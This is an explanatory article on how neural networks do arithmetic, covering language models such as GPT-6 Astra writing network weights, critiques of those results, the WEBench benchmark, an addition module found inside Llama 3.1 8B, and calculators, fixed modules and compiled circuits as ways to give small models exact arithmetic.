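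The NAC version's average error grew from 1.4 for ten images to 7.9 for 100 and 57 for 1,000. Random misreadings that partly cancel would roughly triple the error with each tenfold increase in images, while a constant bias would multiply it by ten. The actual factors were 5.5 and 7.3, so the network probably had both faults. Exact weights in the adder would remove only the part of the bias that the adder causes. Even with a perfect adder, an image reader that is right 99% of the time would read all ten images correctly in about 90% of cases, and all 1,000 in about 0.004%.

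In another experiment, a network trained on 169 of the numbers from 0 to 1,000 had to turn number words such as "five hundred and fifteen" into a value. An LSTM with an ordinary output layer fitted the training numbers almost perfectly but was off by 29.4 on average on new ones. The average error fell to 0.41 with a NALU as the last layer but rose to 114 with a NAC, probably because "seven hundred" requires multiplication. As the NALU version read "seven hundred and two" word by word, its output went from 6.98 to 699.9, 701.3 and finally 702.2.

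An average error of 0.41 is close to the 0.5 at which rounding gives the wrong whole number. For "twenty seven and eighty", a kind of phrase absent from the training data, the network output 106.1 instead of 107. The combined training clearly outperformed the plain LSTM, but it did not produce an exact system.

### Language models that write weights

No formula gives the weights of a network that reads digits, but a large language model contains a lot of information about what digits look like. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read, edit and write the weights of other networks without any training. Given 17,253 printed weights from a small network, it named the game that the network played. It also raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by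 editing 0.016% of that model's weights. Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimise network weights directly.

Astra's most relevant result is a complete network for the game Breakout, written in a single reply. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that the network scored 517 points, while one that Takehi and colleagues had trained by trial and error for 500 million steps scored 25. Maier points out that Astra first designed a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then turned that program into weights. The paper lacks the obvious comparison with the same program written as ordinary code.

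In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute tested three new Breakout networks by Astra, which scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra's Python programs for such games scored higher than its networks. Two language models translated one of the networks back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The trained network was probably a weak baseline too, since better-tuned training elsewhere has reached about 679 points, though perhaps under different conditions.

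The mathematics result also has an ordinary explanation. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it runs out of space, and the edit reduced the share of answers that did so from 93% to 33%. This removed an obstacle to answering but added no mathematical ability, as Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that Astra made this edit with Python programs, not just by looking at raw weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing method that pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) got the same effect with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights.

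*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) compares writing weights directly to writing machine code, which is impressive but rarely the best way to make a program. The critics are right about what the experiments mean, though the main results hold up. A language model that turns a program into weights does the work of a compiler, and it still needs a program to start from.

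Goworek and colleagues also tried a task without an obvious program. They asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, but gave it no images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Matching each image to the closest average picture of a digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same design gives 96.7%. The matching method is a simple formula that uses the training images, and it closes most of the gap between Astra's networks and the trained one. Astra's networks therefore did worse mainly because Astra lacked data, and gradient descent accounts for the smaller part of the difference.

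Weights in a language model can also come from data without gradient descent. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that fills 97% of the new model's storage with tables of statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. Gradient descent then trained a network of 103 million parameters on top. The tables were not trained in the usual sense, but nobody could have written them down without the text.

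### WEBench

In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) introduced WEBench, a larger test that separates tasks with calculable answers from tasks that depend on unseen data. In its 210 tasks, a language model must build, change or analyse small networks. The model can write Python programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it may not train anything or fit weights to a network's outputs. Each task has at least three instances, most of them with different networks.

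GPT-6 Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored instances. The table groups them by what determines the correct answer.

| Correct answer depends on | All tasks | Construction tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied weights and the task description | 448 of 448 | 85 of 85 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | – |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 | 19 of 41 |

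One of the construction tasks is to compile a program into a recurrent network that follows it for 100,000 steps. This is the same kind of problem as building an adder from its rules, and Astra never failed at it. Another task was to find how many steps a counting network takes before its outputs repeat. The number could exceed 10¹³, far more steps than Astra could simulate, so Astra read the period of each counter from the weights and combined the periods with the Chinese remainder theorem.

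Most of the 22 failures in construction don't show where training becomes necessary. Twenty came from one family of tasks, in which Astra received a trained classifier for 20 breeds of cat and dog and had to rewrite its last layer to recognise groups of breeds. In the version with ten pairs of breeds, Astra averaged each pair's weights or did something close to it, and all ten attempts failed.

Averaging fails because each photograph shows only one of the two breeds. If a photograph scores 10 for its own breed and 2 for the other, the average is 6, and a wrong class with a score of 7 wins. Taking the larger of the two weights for each input works better because the inputs to this layer are never negative, so the combined score cannot fall below that of the correct breed. This rule requires no photographs and passed on eight of the ten networks. Astra found it without further help once it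 was told in the task description that the inputs are never negative.

A newer model, Astra 6.2, has since closed much of the gap. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani compared eight models on 30 instances from tasks on which the original Astra did worst. The original passed 13 and Astra 6.2 passed 29. On the 15 instances with unseen photographs, the original passed 1 and Astra 6.2 passed 14. Choosing the original's worst tasks exaggerates the difference between the two models, but it does not explain why Astra 6.2 passed nearly every instance.

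Even so, these results are weak evidence against training, because almost all the networks that handle photographs in WEBench had already been trained on photographs. In one task, Astra recovered statistics about the training images from values stored in a normalisation layer. In the only family of tasks that supplied no weights, Astra had to write a classifier for two kinds of photograph from their names alone. Guessing would be right half the time. Astra passed one of the three instances that required 70% accuracy and all four that had a lower pass mark.

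### Circles inside Llama

Large language models learn to add without anyone designing an adder for them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in the 18th layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number by its position on four circles, one for each remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 17, these remainders are 1, 2, 7 and 17.

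The module adds on each circle separately. For 8 + 6, the remainders are:

| Circle | 8 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The circle for 100 alone could identify every number from 0 to 99, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. They are 36° apart on the circle for 10 and on opposite sides of the circle for 2. Goodfire suggests that the smaller circles help distinguish neighbours, but considers the question open. All four periods divide 100, so 17 and 117 have the same four positions. Adding longer numbers therefore requires an additional method, such as working through the digits in groups and carrying between them.

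Llama uses the same module to answer questions about dates. When asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February. When Goodfire moved the module's output around the circles, the answer changed to a different month. This is good evidence that the module affects the answer. However, Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so the experiment does not measure how much the model normally relies on them.

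A designer could write the modular sums by hand. Training also produced the conversion from "August" to 8 and back, and connected both to an adder that other tasks use. Nobody had listed those tasks beforehand.

Language models vary greatly in how well they calculate. GPT-6.1 Sol made only three mistakes on Mohsenvand's 220 problems, but Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, is far worse. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) reports that, without tools, the smaller model got at most 2% of sums right at any length from 17 digits on. Writing out its reasoning did not help much. It solved 15% of 15-digit sums and none with 20 digits, usually because it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens before answering.

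### Calculators, fixed modules and compiled programs

There are three main ways to give such a model exact arithmetic, and each leaves something to learn.

| Method | Where the arithmetic happens | What still has to be learned |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | In a separate program | When to calculate, what to enter and how to use the result |
| Fixed module | In a unit inside the network | How to pass numbers in and out, and when to use the unit |
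| Compiled program | In weights added to the model | How to represent digits, and how to recognise the problem in ordinary language |

A calculator is the simplest choice, and it can be exact for numbers of any practical length. The model exchanges text with it, so no gradient passes through the calculator. Training must instead rely on good examples of calculator use or on rewards for correct final answers.

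Perfect arithmetic may help surprisingly little. Rivadeneira Quintero tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 400 word problems with large numbers, and the model solved 23.5% of them while writing out its reasoning. A perfect calculator for addition and subtraction raised this to 28.25%, and one for all four operations raised it to 32.0%. Most of the remaining errors presumably came from misunderstanding the problem or choosing the wrong calculation. A stronger model such as GPT-6.1 Sol would make fewer of these errors, but it also makes so few arithmetic errors that a calculator would have little to correct.

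A fixed module avoids going through text. Rivadeneira Quintero cites a system by Granitzer and others that puts a frozen unit inside the small language model Gemma 3 1B. Training sets only the parts that write to the unit, read from it and decide when to use it. The system solved all 750 problems in a public test of keeping track of objects as people swap them. The task is not arithmetic, but the work is divided between fixed and trained parts in the same way. An arithmetic module calculates exactly, but its answer will be wrong if the trained parts give it a wrong digit.

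For the third method, Rivadeneira Quintero had an AI coding agent write arithmetic directly into small language models. The agent added attention heads and neurons to the existing layers, behind gates that stay at zero unless the input contains a particular form of question. The agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits, but all ten official attempts still produced models that correctly answered all 3,000 test sums, which had up to 30 digits.

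One of these adders first checks that the word "Reply" is in its expected place. It then finds the length of the numbers and fetches the two digits for the current column. Further layers determine the carry from a limited number of neighbouring columns, and the last layer adds the carry to the two digits and keeps only the ones digit of the sum.

The limited number of columns makes the adders inexact. Depending on the version, they can make a mistake when five to eight consecutive columns each have digits that sum to 9. In the 3,000 random test sums, the expected number of runs of at least five such columns is about 0.3, and the expected number of runs of at least eight is about 0.00025. Weights written by an agent can therefore fail on long carries, as the trained Neural GPU did.

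The agent also wrote multiplication into Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. It could test only factors of up to 6 digits, but the edited models were right on every test problem with 13 to 20 digits. Rivadeneira Quintero also trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, on as many examples as the agent could have run, and the LoRA got at most 0.5% of those problems right. The comparison favours the agent, because it had a manual describing a working design, while the LoRA was trained only on examples. Better ways to train for longer numbers are also known.

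These additions depend on what the host model has already learned, so the agent had to measure how the model represents digits and positions before connecting its circuits to them. The connection can be fragile. On a laptop's graphics processor, three of the five multiplication versions for Qwen gave the same wrong answer as the unmodified model to a problem they had solved on the test hardware. The arithmetic also works only for a fixed wording, so an ordinary word problem does not activate it.

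Rivadeneira Quintero combined similar additions for six reasoning tasks in one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The tasks included following directions and evaluating logical expressions, which have simple rules once the wording is fixed. On a benchmark of 24 tasks, the model's score rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above that of a related model with almost five times as many parameters. The scores on the other 18 tasks did not change.
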